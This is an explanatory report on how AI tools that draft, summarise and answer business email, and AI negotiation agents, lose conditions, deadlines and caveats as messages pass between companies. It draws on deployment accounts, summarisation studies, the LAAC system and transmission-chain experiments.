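# Information loss and coordination when AI agents handle communication between organisations

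## How AI agents came to stand between organisations

Companies deal with one another largely in writing, such as quotations, orders, delivery notices, complaints and contract changes. Since the early 2020s they have used AI systems for a growing share of both the writing and the reading. One system drafts the supplier's email, another summarises it for the buyer, and sometimes a third writes the reply. A fact that matters to the buyer's decision can be lost at any of these steps. Even if neither company has lied, the two can then act on different understandings of the same deal.

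Automation entered this correspondence through procurement, the part of a company that buys from suppliers, and through email. Fortune (2021) reported that Walmart was using negotiating software from the startup Pactum with its "long tail" of suppliers, whose contracts were individually worth too little for a buyer's attention. Rand, one of Pactum's founders, estimated that an average Fortune 500 company had $240 million locked up in such neglected deals. This is a seller's estimate, but it explains why the practice began with negotiations that no employee was conducting. In email, Munis (2026), in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*, reported that Gmail had more than 3 billion users when Google extended the service's AI summarising and writing tools in January 2026.

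### Terms

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text after training on a great deal of it) that uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal. The agents in this report do so by reading, writing or sending messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that plans, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. A button that summarises an email once has no such loop, so it is not an agent under this definition. Its summary can still leave out a delivery condition, and much of the information loss between companies may well happen in features this simple.

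The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The counterparty is the organisation on the other side of the exchange.

A material fact is one that would change what a reasonable recipient decides (the law applies narrower tests). In business, many material facts are qualifiers, meaning conditions, exceptions, deadlines or expressions of doubt that limit a statement. An omission is something that was in the source but is missing from the message. A suspicious reader can query a false addition because it appears in the message, but can find an omission only by going back to the original messages and documents.

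A separate problem arises when the original message lacks a fact that the recipient needs. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request to a booking agent accurately and in full. Neither the contractor nor the chatbot has mentioned a departure airport, so the booking agent assumes, as it usually does, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and it books business class from the wrong airport.

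### One offer, from notes to reply

The following example is invented. A supplier offers a manufacturer 40 drums of resin at 900 euros each, 36,000 euros in all, for delivery on 6 July 2026. Four qualifiers limit the offer:

- Delivery depends on the renewal of an import permit by 19 June.
- Freight is extra.
- This batch has a temperature rating of 80 °C instead of the usual 95 °C.
- The offer lapses at 17:00 on 12 June.

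The lower rating makes no difference if the buyer is making a part that never gets hotter than 60 °C, but it rules out use in a housing that runs at 90 °C. The supplier's drafting system has no access to the operating temperature. The buyer's summarising system may not either, since the specification is probably in an engineering file, not the mailbox.

The supplier's sales manager types a few notes and asks an AI tool to turn them into an email. Gmail's "Help me write" works this way, drafting or rewriting a message from a short prompt, according to Search Engine World's *Gmail Gets AI Treatment with Gemini Inbox Features* (2026). Information can already be lost at this stage. The manager may forget to put the temperature rating in the prompt, or the tool may leave it out of the draft, perhaps softening it to a remark that specifications can vary. But the manager knows the facts and can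 still check the draft, and no later reader will be better placed to notice what is missing.

Delivery changes nothing. The mail servers carry the text that the manager sent, and the full email now sits in the buyer's mailbox.

The next step is the summary, the first point at which a person may no longer read the original. When a user opens an email with dozens of replies, Gmail condenses the conversation into key points. It also answers questions about the inbox so that users don't have to search through it, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the thread summaries were free to all users, while the inbox answers were for paying subscribers and cited the threads they drew on. Google has also begun to change what users see before they open an email. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a view, then reaching some users, that replaces the chronological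 list with "priority clusters" and a "Catch me up" summary of recent mail. A month later Barnes (2026), in *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers*, announced that several of the new features would also reach companies, starting with Google's Gemini Alpha customers.

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing officer sees this summary: "Supplier offers 40 drums of resin at €900 each, delivery 6 July." It is consistent with the email but omits all four qualifiers. A careful officer with €36,000 to spend would probably open the email, which is one click away. An officer who has two hundred other messages and assumes the offer repeats a familiar order might not. Experimenters have measured how often AI summaries drop details of this kind. Ranking can also cause harm. The offer lapses on the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, so the officer will miss it if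 the email is in a cluster they don't open until Monday.

The officer then tells the AI tool to accept, and it writes a polite confirmation of 40 drums at 900 euros for 6 July. The tool may include the qualifiers if it works from the whole thread, but it can't restore them if it works only from the summary or the officer's one-line instruction. The supplier's inbox then condenses the confirmation to something like "Buyer accepts". The sales manager now believes that the manufacturer has knowingly taken the 80 °C batch and will pay the freight, while the officer believes that the 36,000 euros covers the usual resin and its delivery. The full text in the manufacturer's mailbox would correct the officer's mistake, but the officer has not read it.

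### How much a company hands over

In the resin story, a person pressed "send" both times. This is the lowest degree of delegation, in which AI suggests text and a person sends it. The person can catch an error in the outgoing message if they know what it should contain. The purchasing officer didn't know this because they had read only the summary.

At the next degree, AI reads incoming messages and answers them within limits set by its principal. *The Procurement Campaign That Gets You Better Commercial Terms* (2026), by the software vendor Pactum, describes such an arrangement. The buyer's procurement team sets the strategy, limits and financial parameters before the agents contact any supplier. The agents then negotiate payment terms, discounts and rebates, close deals within the limits and pass them to the signing service DocuSign. They refer anything outside the limits to a person.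 An ordinary negotiation can therefore run from first contact to signature without any of the buyer's employees reading it.

How much this protects the buyer depends on what the limits cover. If an agent must refer any price above 950 euros to a person, it could still accept the resin offer at 900 euros and buy the wrong batch without exceeding its authority, because the rule doesn't cover temperature.

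At the highest degree of delegation, both companies have agents that deal with each other directly. A person may see the finished contract, or only a line in a monthly report. No person at either company reads the exchange as it happens, so a qualifier can be lost without anyone noticing, unless one side's limits happen to stop the deal. Most of what researchers know about how agents behave in this arrangement comes from bargaining experiments, since companies have so far seldom set it up on purpose.

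### What is in use in 2026

Supplier negotiation has the longest record. ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference, reports the results of Walmart's pilot of Pactum's negotiation chatbot, citing a *Harvard Business Review* article. Walmart invited 100 small suppliers, and the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. The talks took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and gained an average of 35 extra days to pay. It later extended the tool to transport rates, some goods for resale and some mid-sized suppliers. Pactum reports the same 35 days but a 68% agreement rate, possibly from a later count.

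The practice has since spread. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that use AI negotiators at scale to agree binding terms. Walmart uses them to negotiate payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* claims that the company has more than 50 large customers and that one of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations.

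Pactum also reports that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its agent to a human negotiator. It does not say how many suppliers answered. Pactum also says these campaigns reach suppliers whom buyers usually ignore, so many of them may have had little human negotiation to compare it with. A larger problem is that Pactum's figures cover agreements, days, money and satisfaction, but not whether suppliers understood the terms, so a supplier who misread a rebate clause would count as a success.

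In freight the work is faster and more repetitive. Carriers, the firms that own the trucks, contact a broker to find loads, and the two sides agree on a rate. For the broker Circle Logistics, AI agents from the startup HappyRobot present the load, negotiate the rate, confirm the booking, run fraud checks and feed the data into Circle's systems. HappyRobot claims that Circle books 18% of its freight with "zero human touch". The company also says it chose to focus on the 99% of interactions that are common and not to chase edge cases. That is sensible when call volumes are high, but a batch with an unusual temperature rating is an edge case.

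DHL (2025), a customer's account, supports the general picture. It states that HappyRobot's agents handle phone calls and emails on their own in DHL's contract logistics division, where they schedule appointments, follow up with drivers and coordinate urgent warehouse work. DHL says the deployments "target" hundreds of thousands of emails and millions of voice minutes a year, so these figures are not a count of what the agents have handled.

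AgentMail, a San Francisco startup, sells email addresses that belong to AI agents. A program can create an inbox with a single request, and the agent can then use it to receive, search and answer mail. In *We've raised $6M to build the first email inboxes for AI agents*, Aujla says the uses include agents that coordinate dozens of carriers and procurement bots that negotiate with vendors. He adds that some agents have signed up with no developer involved.

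AgentMail's scale is hard to determine. Aujla, who runs the company, writes of thousands of people and millions of agents. The Next Web's *AgentMail raises $6M to give AI agents their own email inboxes* (2026), which also relies on him, reports tens of thousands of people, hundreds of thousands of agents and over 500 business customers. AgentMail limits an inbox to ten outgoing emails a day until a human verifies it.

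### The person at the other end

In many of these deployments only one side has an agent. Reid and colleagues describe the suppliers in the Walmart negotiations as "currently human" and the carriers who deal with HappyRobot's agents as "largely human for now". HappyRobot's "zero human touch" presumably refers only to Circle's staff, since a dispatcher or driver is still on the line. More broadly, Reid and colleagues found that, as of mid-2026, companies kept their outward-facing agents on narrow, high-volume tasks under strict limits and rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. Their findings rest on conversations with selected marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, so they could miss less visible experiments.

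Agents occasionally talk to each other directly. In October 2026, The Indian Express carried a New York Times report of a dinner in New York for founders and investors, during which 14 of their agents talked in a chatroom. The organiser let each agent share only what its owner had permitted. Her agent opened by asking the others to request a favour and offer one, but some misunderstood and asked a question instead.

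A company cannot easily tell when an AI agent has replaced the person it was dealing with. A supplier may start using an agent to communicate, or a customer may use a browser that acts for them. Reid and colleagues warn that a system tested only with people may then behave in ways nobody has tested. Offering a separate interface for agents does not solve this, because an undeclared agent can still use the one meant for people. Large retailers have taken different approaches to shopping agents. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that Walmart announced profiles through which a shopper's agent can buy either with approval for each purchase or up to a spending limit, while Amazon blocks outside shopping agents.

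Those are consumer purchases on a retailer's own site, where the retailer can at least try to set the terms of entry. Email between companies has no equivalent control. A supplier whose staff answer a buyer's agent this year can have an agent answer from the same address next year without announcing the change. Two companies that each agreed to limited delegation would then have agents dealing directly with each other, although neither had decided on it.

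## What AI leaves out when it drafts, summarises or answers a message

### Drafting from thin notes

The sales manager in the resin example could fit the whole offer into about 25 words: "40 drums resin, 900 each, 6 July if permit renewed by 19 June, plus freight, 80 °C batch, valid to 17:00 on 12 June." A finished email is usually much longer. In the user study for *PersonaMail* (2026), a tool that learns how a person likes to write, the 24 emails participants wrote with a language model averaged 201 words. At that length, the model would add about 175 words to the manager's 25.

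A language model produces text that is likely given its prompt and the text it was trained on. Sales emails usually promise good service, so a draft might well include "We are pleased to confirm delivery on 6 July", even if the manager gave no such assurance because delivery depends on a permit. Training may also make models less likely to hedge. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) suggest that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. They offer this as a possible explanation for errors in summaries but did not test it.

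Drafting tools also turn specifics into general language, and readers often like the result. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from several scientific fields compared scientific summaries with versions a model had simplified, and preferred the model's version for ease of understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But the model had also replaced exact terms such as "NP-hard", which describes how difficult a problem is to compute, with less precise paraphrases. A manager who asks for a friendlier version of the resin offer could get "suitable for most applications" instead of "80 °C", and might well think it reads better.

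Some *PersonaMail* participants gave the model only a brief prompt and a tone label such as "polite", then found that the label hadn't conveyed what they meant. They could notice the wrong tone by reading the draft, but reading it would not reveal that a detail such as a temperature rating was missing.

The buyer now has to read 200 words instead of 25, which is a good reason to use a summariser. Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, call this cycle of inflating and compressing text "communication theater". The cycle is wasteful, and it can also lose what was in the manager's notes, because the summariser receives only the email, which doesn't show which words came from the manager and which from the model.

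### How a summary loses its qualifiers

Every summary leaves something out, and a length limit makes it leave out more. *ThreadSumm* (2026), which presents a method for summarising online discussions, includes a test in which five-sentence summaries scored lower than longer ones on every measure. The biggest drop was in ROUGE, which counts the wording that a summary shares with a reference summary. SummaC, which estimates whether a summary is consistent with its source, barely changed. This is roughly what we would expect if short summaries lose content without becoming false. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) likewise point out that a summary can omit a decisive condition or quantity even when the source supports every statement in it.

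The other cause is the choice of what to keep. *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of hospital records, distinguishes the salience of a source sentence from its coverage. Salience is the probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content in a summary, given the whole record. The researchers estimate it from clinicians' past summaries. Coverage is whether the summary leaves the content out, reflects it indirectly or states it directly. The omissions to worry about are sentences with high salience and no coverage.

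An ordinary email summariser probably doesn't make this calculation explicitly, but its output still depends on what summaries of similar texts tend to contain. Summaries of sales offers tend to contain the price, quantity and date. A summary of a normal offer can safely skip the temperature rating, and nothing in this email shows that the buyer needs more than 80 °C.

In the resin case, length is the smaller problem. Gmail's summaries averaged about 29 words in one test, and the whole offer fits within that length: "40 resin drums at €900 plus freight; delivery 6 July if import permit renewed by 19 June; batch rated 80 °C, not 95 °C; offer lapses 17:00, 12 June." A more plausible AI summary, invented for this example, is three words shorter: "Supplier offers 40 drums of resin at €900 each (€36,000 total), with delivery planned for 6 July pending an import permit. Please confirm by 12 June."

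| Qualifier in the email | What the summary keeps | What the purchasing officer may think |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery depends on renewal of the permit by 19 June | The permit, without the date | The permit is a formality |
| Freight is extra | Nothing | €36,000 is the full cost |
| This batch has an 80 °C rating, not 95 °C | Nothing | This is the usual resin |
| The offer lapses at 17:00 on 12 June | The date, as a request | A reply that evening will do |

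Two qualifiers are missing and two are weaker. The word "total" is correct for the drums, but without the freight condition it reads as the cost of the whole purchase, which makes the omission worse.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often AI summaries of scientific texts leave out the limits on a finding. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and looked for three changes: a result about a stated number or group became a claim about a whole category, a past-tense finding became a present-tense one, or a description became a recommendation. Across all models, the odds of such a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts.

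One example concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The abstract stated that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg over 26 weeks improved young patients' blood sugar control more than a placebo did, but had no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It left out the doses, the period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it implied broader safety than the abstract did.

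The odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 as for the original abstracts, while the three Claude models, from Anthropic, did not differ significantly from the originals. On average, an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds, although with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the excess over the originals fell from 11 to 4 percentage points. A company therefore can't assume that an extra line in the prompt will preserve its qualifiers. Setting the models' temperature (the randomness of their output) to zero cut the odds by 76%, but most office users have no access to that setting.

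These figures don't give an error rate for business email. The study counts a switch from past to present tense as an error, though this would rarely matter in a price quote. It has no category for a missing deadline or an extra charge. The closest match to dropping a condition from an offer is dropping the limits on who a result applies to.

Legal texts and meetings also contain qualifiers that a summary can drop. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models on Korean court work, includes a summary that correctly reports that a contract was void because one party lacked the capacity to decide, but omits the courts' reasoning and the fact that the plaintiff's filing was still procedurally valid. Experts rejected this summary, but a small Qwen model accepted it. Meeting summaries can turn a proposal into a decision, for example by changing "We could perhaps do 6 July" to "delivery agreed for 6 July".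 The annotation rules in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of AI-written minutes, treat a recorded decision as unsupported if the participants only suggested it.

### Tests on real inboxes

BuzzStream's *AI-Generated Email Summaries* and Aira's *AI email summaries* report a joint study of 628 summaries written by Google, Apple and Microsoft's AI tools, collected in March and April 2026. BuzzStream sells software for email outreach and Aira runs publicity campaigns, so both gain from advice about writing emails for AI readers. The evidence is weak, but it concerns products people use.

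The two firms took 13 publicity campaigns and wrote between 4 and 11 versions of the email for each, changing one element at a time. They sent every version to two addresses at each provider. Google's summaries averaged 29 words, Apple's 50 and Microsoft's 157. Microsoft's Copilot summarised the same email in 290 words for one recipient and 87 for another. The first half of the email supplied 87% of the content in Google's summaries, 82% in Apple's and 65% in Microsoft's.

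Order also mattered within lists, at least in Google's summaries, which included the first bullet point 69% of the time and each of the next three between 15% and 33% of the time. If the resin email lists the permit, the freight, the rating and the deadline in that order, the permit is much more likely than the others to appear in the summary. Details in an attached specification sheet would be even less likely to appear, since BuzzStream found no summary that used the contents of an attachment in any meaningful way. Copilot usually mentioned only that an attachment existed.

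Apple's summaries misrepresented the email 33% of the time, Microsoft's 30% and Google's 11%. BuzzStream reports this as "roughly one in three times across all platforms", which its own figure for Google contradicts. Aira's "up to a third" is correct. Google's rate may be lower partly because its summaries are shorter and so make fewer statements that can be wrong. Microsoft Copilot's summaries were more than five times as long as Google's but less than three times as likely to contain a misrepresentation.

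How the firms judged misrepresentation is less clear. Their staff reviewed the summaries by hand, with Anthropic's Claude helping in part of the wider analysis, and they report no figure for how often two reviewers agreed. Aira lists four kinds of error: overgeneralisation, confusion between similar figures, distortion of an expert's comments and misread context. In one example, according to BuzzStream, an expert advised drivers to keep a car "as charged as possible", and the summary changed this to "charging to 40-80%". Aira quotes more of the email, in which the expert added that "around 40-80% is ideal". Some readers would call the summary fair after seeing that sentence, so the judgement depends heavily on the reviewer.

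People can be unreliable at marking errors in AI-written text, even in a carefully prepared study. For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 people to mark errors in short AI-written hotel descriptions for the travel site trivago. They ran three pilots and offered a bonus for careful work, yet only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks. The company's experts examined a sample of the marked errors and found that slightly over half were not errors.

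For the resin buyer, the bigger gap in the email study is that it didn't count omissions, so a 29-word summary that left out the freight condition would pass as accurate. Small tests by marketing firms don't fill this gap, and their results conflict even on the simpler question of whether Apple's summaries of identical emails vary. Silverman, in *AI email summaries are rewriting your message*, reports that they differed, while Oracle's own test found them very consistent between participants.

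In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluates its trial of Copilot from October to December 2024. The department had 1,000 licences and asked the holders to keep a diary for a week. It analysed 300 diaries, which recorded 1,424 uses, including 234 meeting summaries or transcripts, 167 emails written and 153 summaries of emails or other written messages. Overall, 72% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied. Some reported hallucinations (content that the tool had made up), and the evaluation found that staff checked its output inconsistently.

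Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to what a summary leaves out, since someone who hasn't read the email will be just as pleased with a summary that dropped the temperature rating. Volunteers also wrote 82% of the diaries. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* quotes a participant in a wider government trial who said Copilot was strong on key themes but struggled with nuanced or context-heavy material. That is one person's impression, but it fits the pattern in the resin summary.

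Research on customer support comes closer to testing whether AI summaries record commitments. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert checked whether AI-written notes on 522 cases covered the customer's issue, recorded what the support worker had committed to and were true to the conversation. The second check is the one a buyer would want for a summary of a supplier's email. But it is a yes-or-no question, so notes that record "refund promised" might pass even if the refund depended on returning the goods within a week.

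### Summaries that point back to the email

According to Microsoft's *Summarize emails with finance agents*, its AI agents for finance staff summarise external emails in three or four bullet points, each with a reference to the place in the message where the information appears. These references make the summary easier to check. The feature works only in English and for content that complies with Microsoft's guidelines on responsible AI. Users can regenerate the summary, rate its accuracy or ask for a suggested reply.

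The references help the officer catch false or distorted statements. If a bullet gives the delivery date as 6 July, the officer can follow the reference and will probably see the permit condition in the same sentence. But a fact that has no bullet has no reference either. If the four bullets cover only the price, quantity, delivery date and deadline, all four references could be correct and nothing would lead the officer to the temperature rating.

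Regenerating the summary might reveal the gap, because Microsoft expects the new version to vary slightly. If each version independently had a 70% chance of including the rating, two versions would both omit it only 9% of the time. In practice the versions are unlikely to be independent, since the same model tends to include the same content. An officer who sees nothing wrong also has no reason to regenerate the summary.

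### Whether people lose less

There is some good evidence that AI loses more than people do, most of it about long documents and skilled human writers. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

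The paper's wording, "nearly five times more likely", overstates this a little, because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 55% of the AI summaries did, which is less than three times as many. The comparison also covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. It left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the original abstracts, and all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

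*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with similar results, compared human summaries with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The source texts were novels, popular science, news, academic talks and EU legislation. Three people rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while the GPT and Claude summaries scored higher on coherence.

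The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources. Since the models' longer summaries still conveyed less of what the raters considered informative, a longer length limit alone probably wouldn't close the gap. The human lead grew when Liu and colleagues used newly written summaries that could not have been in any model's training data.

Earlier studies often reached the opposite conclusion. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which readers preferred model summaries or rated them about equal to those of professional freelancers. They attribute these results to the models' high fluency, because a single overall preference mixes fluency with content. This seems plausible, and it should worry anyone who judges an email tool by how well its summaries read.

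The human writers in these comparisons were mostly specialists or paid annotators with time to do the job properly. None was the busy employee whose reading an inbox summary replaces. A purchasing officer with two hundred emails may skim the first lines of the resin offer and miss the same qualifiers, or never open it. The British ministry did watch staff carry out set tasks, but its six sessions with Copilot and five without were spread over four kinds of task, far too few to compare rates of omission. For long documents, skilled people still kept more information than the models of early 2026 did. It is not yet known whether an AI summary loses more than a hurried colleague would, which is the more useful comparison for a business.

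### Answers that meet the request and miss the condition

A reply can ignore a condition even when the model has the whole email. People writing business emails tend to phrase what they want as a request and their conditions as plain statements. A supplier might write "Please confirm your order" but state that "this batch has an 80 °C rating" without asking for a response to it. A model that has learned to carry out requests will therefore tend to write a confirmation: "Thank you for your offer. We are happy to confirm 40 drums at €900 each for delivery on 6 July." This does everything the supplier asked for but doesn't address the rating, the freight or what happens if the permit is late.

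The officer's instruction can narrow the reply further. If the officer types "accept", nothing prompts the tool to draft the reply the company needs, "Can you supply the 95 °C grade instead?" Asking the inbox questions can miss the problem too. The tool can correctly answer "What does the resin cost?" with "€900 a drum" without mentioning that the rating has changed, and an officer who doesn't know about the change won't ask about it.

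*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a study of automated error analysis, gives examples of wrong answers to questions about a meeting transcript. One answer included only some of the people the question asked for. An incomplete list like this is especially easy to accept because every name on it is right. In another answer, the model wrongly reported that information was missing from the transcript.

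One possible remedy is for the tool to ask the user questions before it writes. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) describes a system that does this and drafts the reply from the answers, so the user doesn't have to write a detailed prompt. Asking "Is an 80 °C rating acceptable?" would have stopped the resin order. But the system would still have to recognise that the rating was important enough to ask about, which is the same judgement AI gets wrong in summaries.

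### LAAC: a model between author and recipient

Rafi and colleagues took the idea of asking questions further. In their system, LAAC (LLM as a Communicator), an interview agent questions the author, who doesn't have to write a message. An extraction agent turns the transcript into a structured record, which the author can correct. Instead of reading a message, the recipient asks questions, and a query agent answers them from that record. For a business message, the interviewer might ask about deadlines and action items, so LAAC could in principle catch a qualifier that the sales manager forgot to type.

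Rafi and colleagues tested the system on academic papers, using Claude in all three roles. An expert plays the author of an existing document so that the researchers can compare the record with the original. They set out to measure how faithfully LAAC captures information, how consistent its records are, and how well it answers questions.

The test of capture used five published computer science papers. The record was about 85–90% accurate for abstracts and main contributions, but only 60–70% for detailed methods and statistical results. An author's statement that a system reached 94.3% accuracy might become "high accuracy was achieved". The same loss of detail would turn "80 °C" into "heat-resistant". The method includes a measure of omission, the share of key concepts from the interview missing from the record, but no figure is reported for it.

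In a consistency test, the extraction agent processed one transcript ten times at different temperature settings. A limitation that the author had mentioned appeared in seven of the ten records, so whether the recipient learned of it depended partly on chance. That figure is rough, but limitations are the kind of content that matters most in an offer. Low settings gave more uniform records but sometimes missed nuances, while high settings captured more detail but varied too much.

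The third test used 50 questions. When the record contained the answer, the query agent was accurate 82% of the time. When it didn't, the agent made up a plausible answer 31% of the time instead of saying the record didn't contain one. The paper doesn't report how many questions were in each group. If a third were unanswerable, 31% would be about five made-up answers, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

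Rafi and colleagues observed loss or distortion at both internal handovers, from interview to record and from record to answer. They didn't measure each step separately, so their figures can't show which one causes more loss or distortion. The steps can also make each other's errors worse. Suppose the extraction agent leaves the freight condition out of the record. If the buyer then asks whether the price includes freight, the query agent may wrongly reply that it does, whereas a summary would only have omitted the condition.

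The record also did not adequately separate what the author had said from what the extraction agent had inferred, and the query agent presented both with equal confidence. In a negotiation, the manager might say "the permit usually comes through in a week" and the record might contain "permit expected by mid-June". The buyer would have no way to tell that the supplier never gave a date.

These results are preliminary. The LAAC paper is a position paper that tested a single version of the system and included no business correspondence, although it proposes LAAC for professional emails and business proposals. Its proposed remedies include linking each entry in the record to the interview statement behind it, and requiring the sender to check the record before any recipient can ask questions. The links would expose the invented permit date, but only the sender's check could recover the missing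 temperature rating, and only if the manager reads the record alongside the original notes.

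## How information changes over a chain of AI relays

The resin offer can pass through four AI systems: the tool that drafts the supplier's email, the buyer's summariser, the tool that writes the reply, and the supplier's summariser. Each step is a relay, in which an AI system receives a text and passes on its own version. When each system receives only the previous one's output, the relays form a transmission chain.

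### What a later relay cannot restore

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before seeing Y and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose the buyer thinks that an 80 °C batch and a 95 °C batch are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. An email that states the rating carries the full bit. Now suppose the summariser mentions an 80 °C rating 90% of the time and never mentions the usual 95 °C rating. If the summary contains no rating, the buyer can be about 91% sure that the batch is the usual resin. The summary carries 0.76 bits on average. If further relays treat the rating in the same way, the figure falls to 0.62 bits after two relays and 0.45 after four.

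Information about the original message can never increase along a chain of AI relays if each agent works only from the previous agent's output. This result is the data-processing inequality, which *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) gives in its standard form: if A → B → C is a Markov chain, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B), meaning that C carries no more information about A than B does. In a Markov chain, C depends on A only through B, as a reply written from a summary of an email depends on the email only through that summary.

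The proof splits the information that B and C together carry about A in two ways, as I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) and as I(A;C) + I(A;B|C). In a Markov chain, C adds nothing about A once B is known, so I(A;C|B) is zero. That leaves I(A;B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C). Since mutual information is never negative, I(A;C) cannot exceed I(A;B).

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) points out that the limit holds even for a perfectly rational reader, so a better model at the end of the chain doesn't remove it. A strong model may well fill the gap with "rated to 95 °C" because most such resin is, but for this batch that guess would be wrong.

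*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the inequality to agents that work on each other's outputs in rounds. Information about the original evidence falls when a step turns different inputs into the same output, as summaries and votes do. If a summariser would write the same sentence for an 80 °C batch and a 95 °C batch, the next agent cannot tell from the summary which batch it describes. A later step can recover the lost information if it has direct access to the evidence. For example, a reply tool can get the rating from the original email even if the summary left it out.

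Agents can also add information from elsewhere. *PACE* (2026) discusses a related argument by Tran and Kiela, who used the inequality to compare one agent with several that pass their reasoning to each other. Their bound assumes that the total amount of reasoning is the same in both cases and that the single agent handles long texts well. *PACE* notes that the bound need not hold when the agents have different documents or use different tools. For example, an agent with access to the manufacturer's engineering files could add the 90 °C operating temperature, which was never in the supplier's email, but it still couldn't reconstruct the batch's rating from a summary that left it out.

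The inequality sets a ceiling on what gets through but gives no rate of loss. A relay that copies its input exactly loses nothing.

### Why the loss is not constant

Small losses at each relay could add up. Suppose each of the offer's four qualifiers has a 0.9 probability of surviving a relay, independently of the others. The probability that all four survive is 0.9⁴, or 66%, after one relay and 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, after four. For a 95% chance that all four survive four relays, each qualifier would need about a 99.7% chance of surviving each relay.

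Experiments with transmission chains show that the calculation is wrong to assume that every qualifier has the same chance of being lost at every relay. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 with human participants, who each reproduced a text or picture from the previous person and passed their version to the next. Later researchers found that human retelling tends to simplify a story, weaken its expressions of doubt and separate claims from their sources.

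In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) adapted the design to language models. They ran chains of 50 relays in which models rephrased a text, continued it or took inspiration from it. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and looked for attractors, values that texts drift towards from different starting points. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors. They didn't count facts, so the results can't show whether a delivery condition would have survived.

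For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 items in it, including names, sums, dates, quotations and hedges (expressions of doubt). They then passed the article through 100 relays of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each relay was a fresh call to the model, with no memory and the same instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." They repeated the whole chain 100 times.

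On average, 8.8 of the 26 items (34%) survived all 100 relays. Only about nine were left after the first 20 relays, and the number hardly changed over the next 80. If every item had faced the same constant risk, 34% survival after 100 relays would mean that about 98.9% survived each relay, which would have left about 21 items after 20 relays.

The items differed greatly in their half-life, the number of relays after which half the chains had lost them.

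| Kind of item | Examples from the article | Half-life in relays |
|---|---|---|
| Places, organisations, money, quantities | Riverside, $4.7 million, three libraries | More than 100 |
| People, dates, vote counts | Susan Park, September 2026, 6–3 | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | 27% opposed, "a turning point", two years | 1 to 3 |
| Claims and hedges | An unrealistic timeline, "likely to increase" | 1 |

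The mix of fragile and durable items explains much of the curve. Fragile items disappear within a few relays, leaving mostly items that the model tends to keep. The text also shrank from 195 words to about 50, which left later relays less to cut. Because items differ in how long they last, an average survival rate is a poor predictor of whether any one qualifier will survive. A hedge with a half-life of one relay would have about a 6% chance of surviving four relays, while an item with a half-life of 100 relays would have a 97% chance.

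At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to present the information to a human reader. This recovered almost none of the lost information (the average count rose from 8.7 to 8.8). The data-processing inequality would lead one to expect this, because the model had only the last short text to work from.

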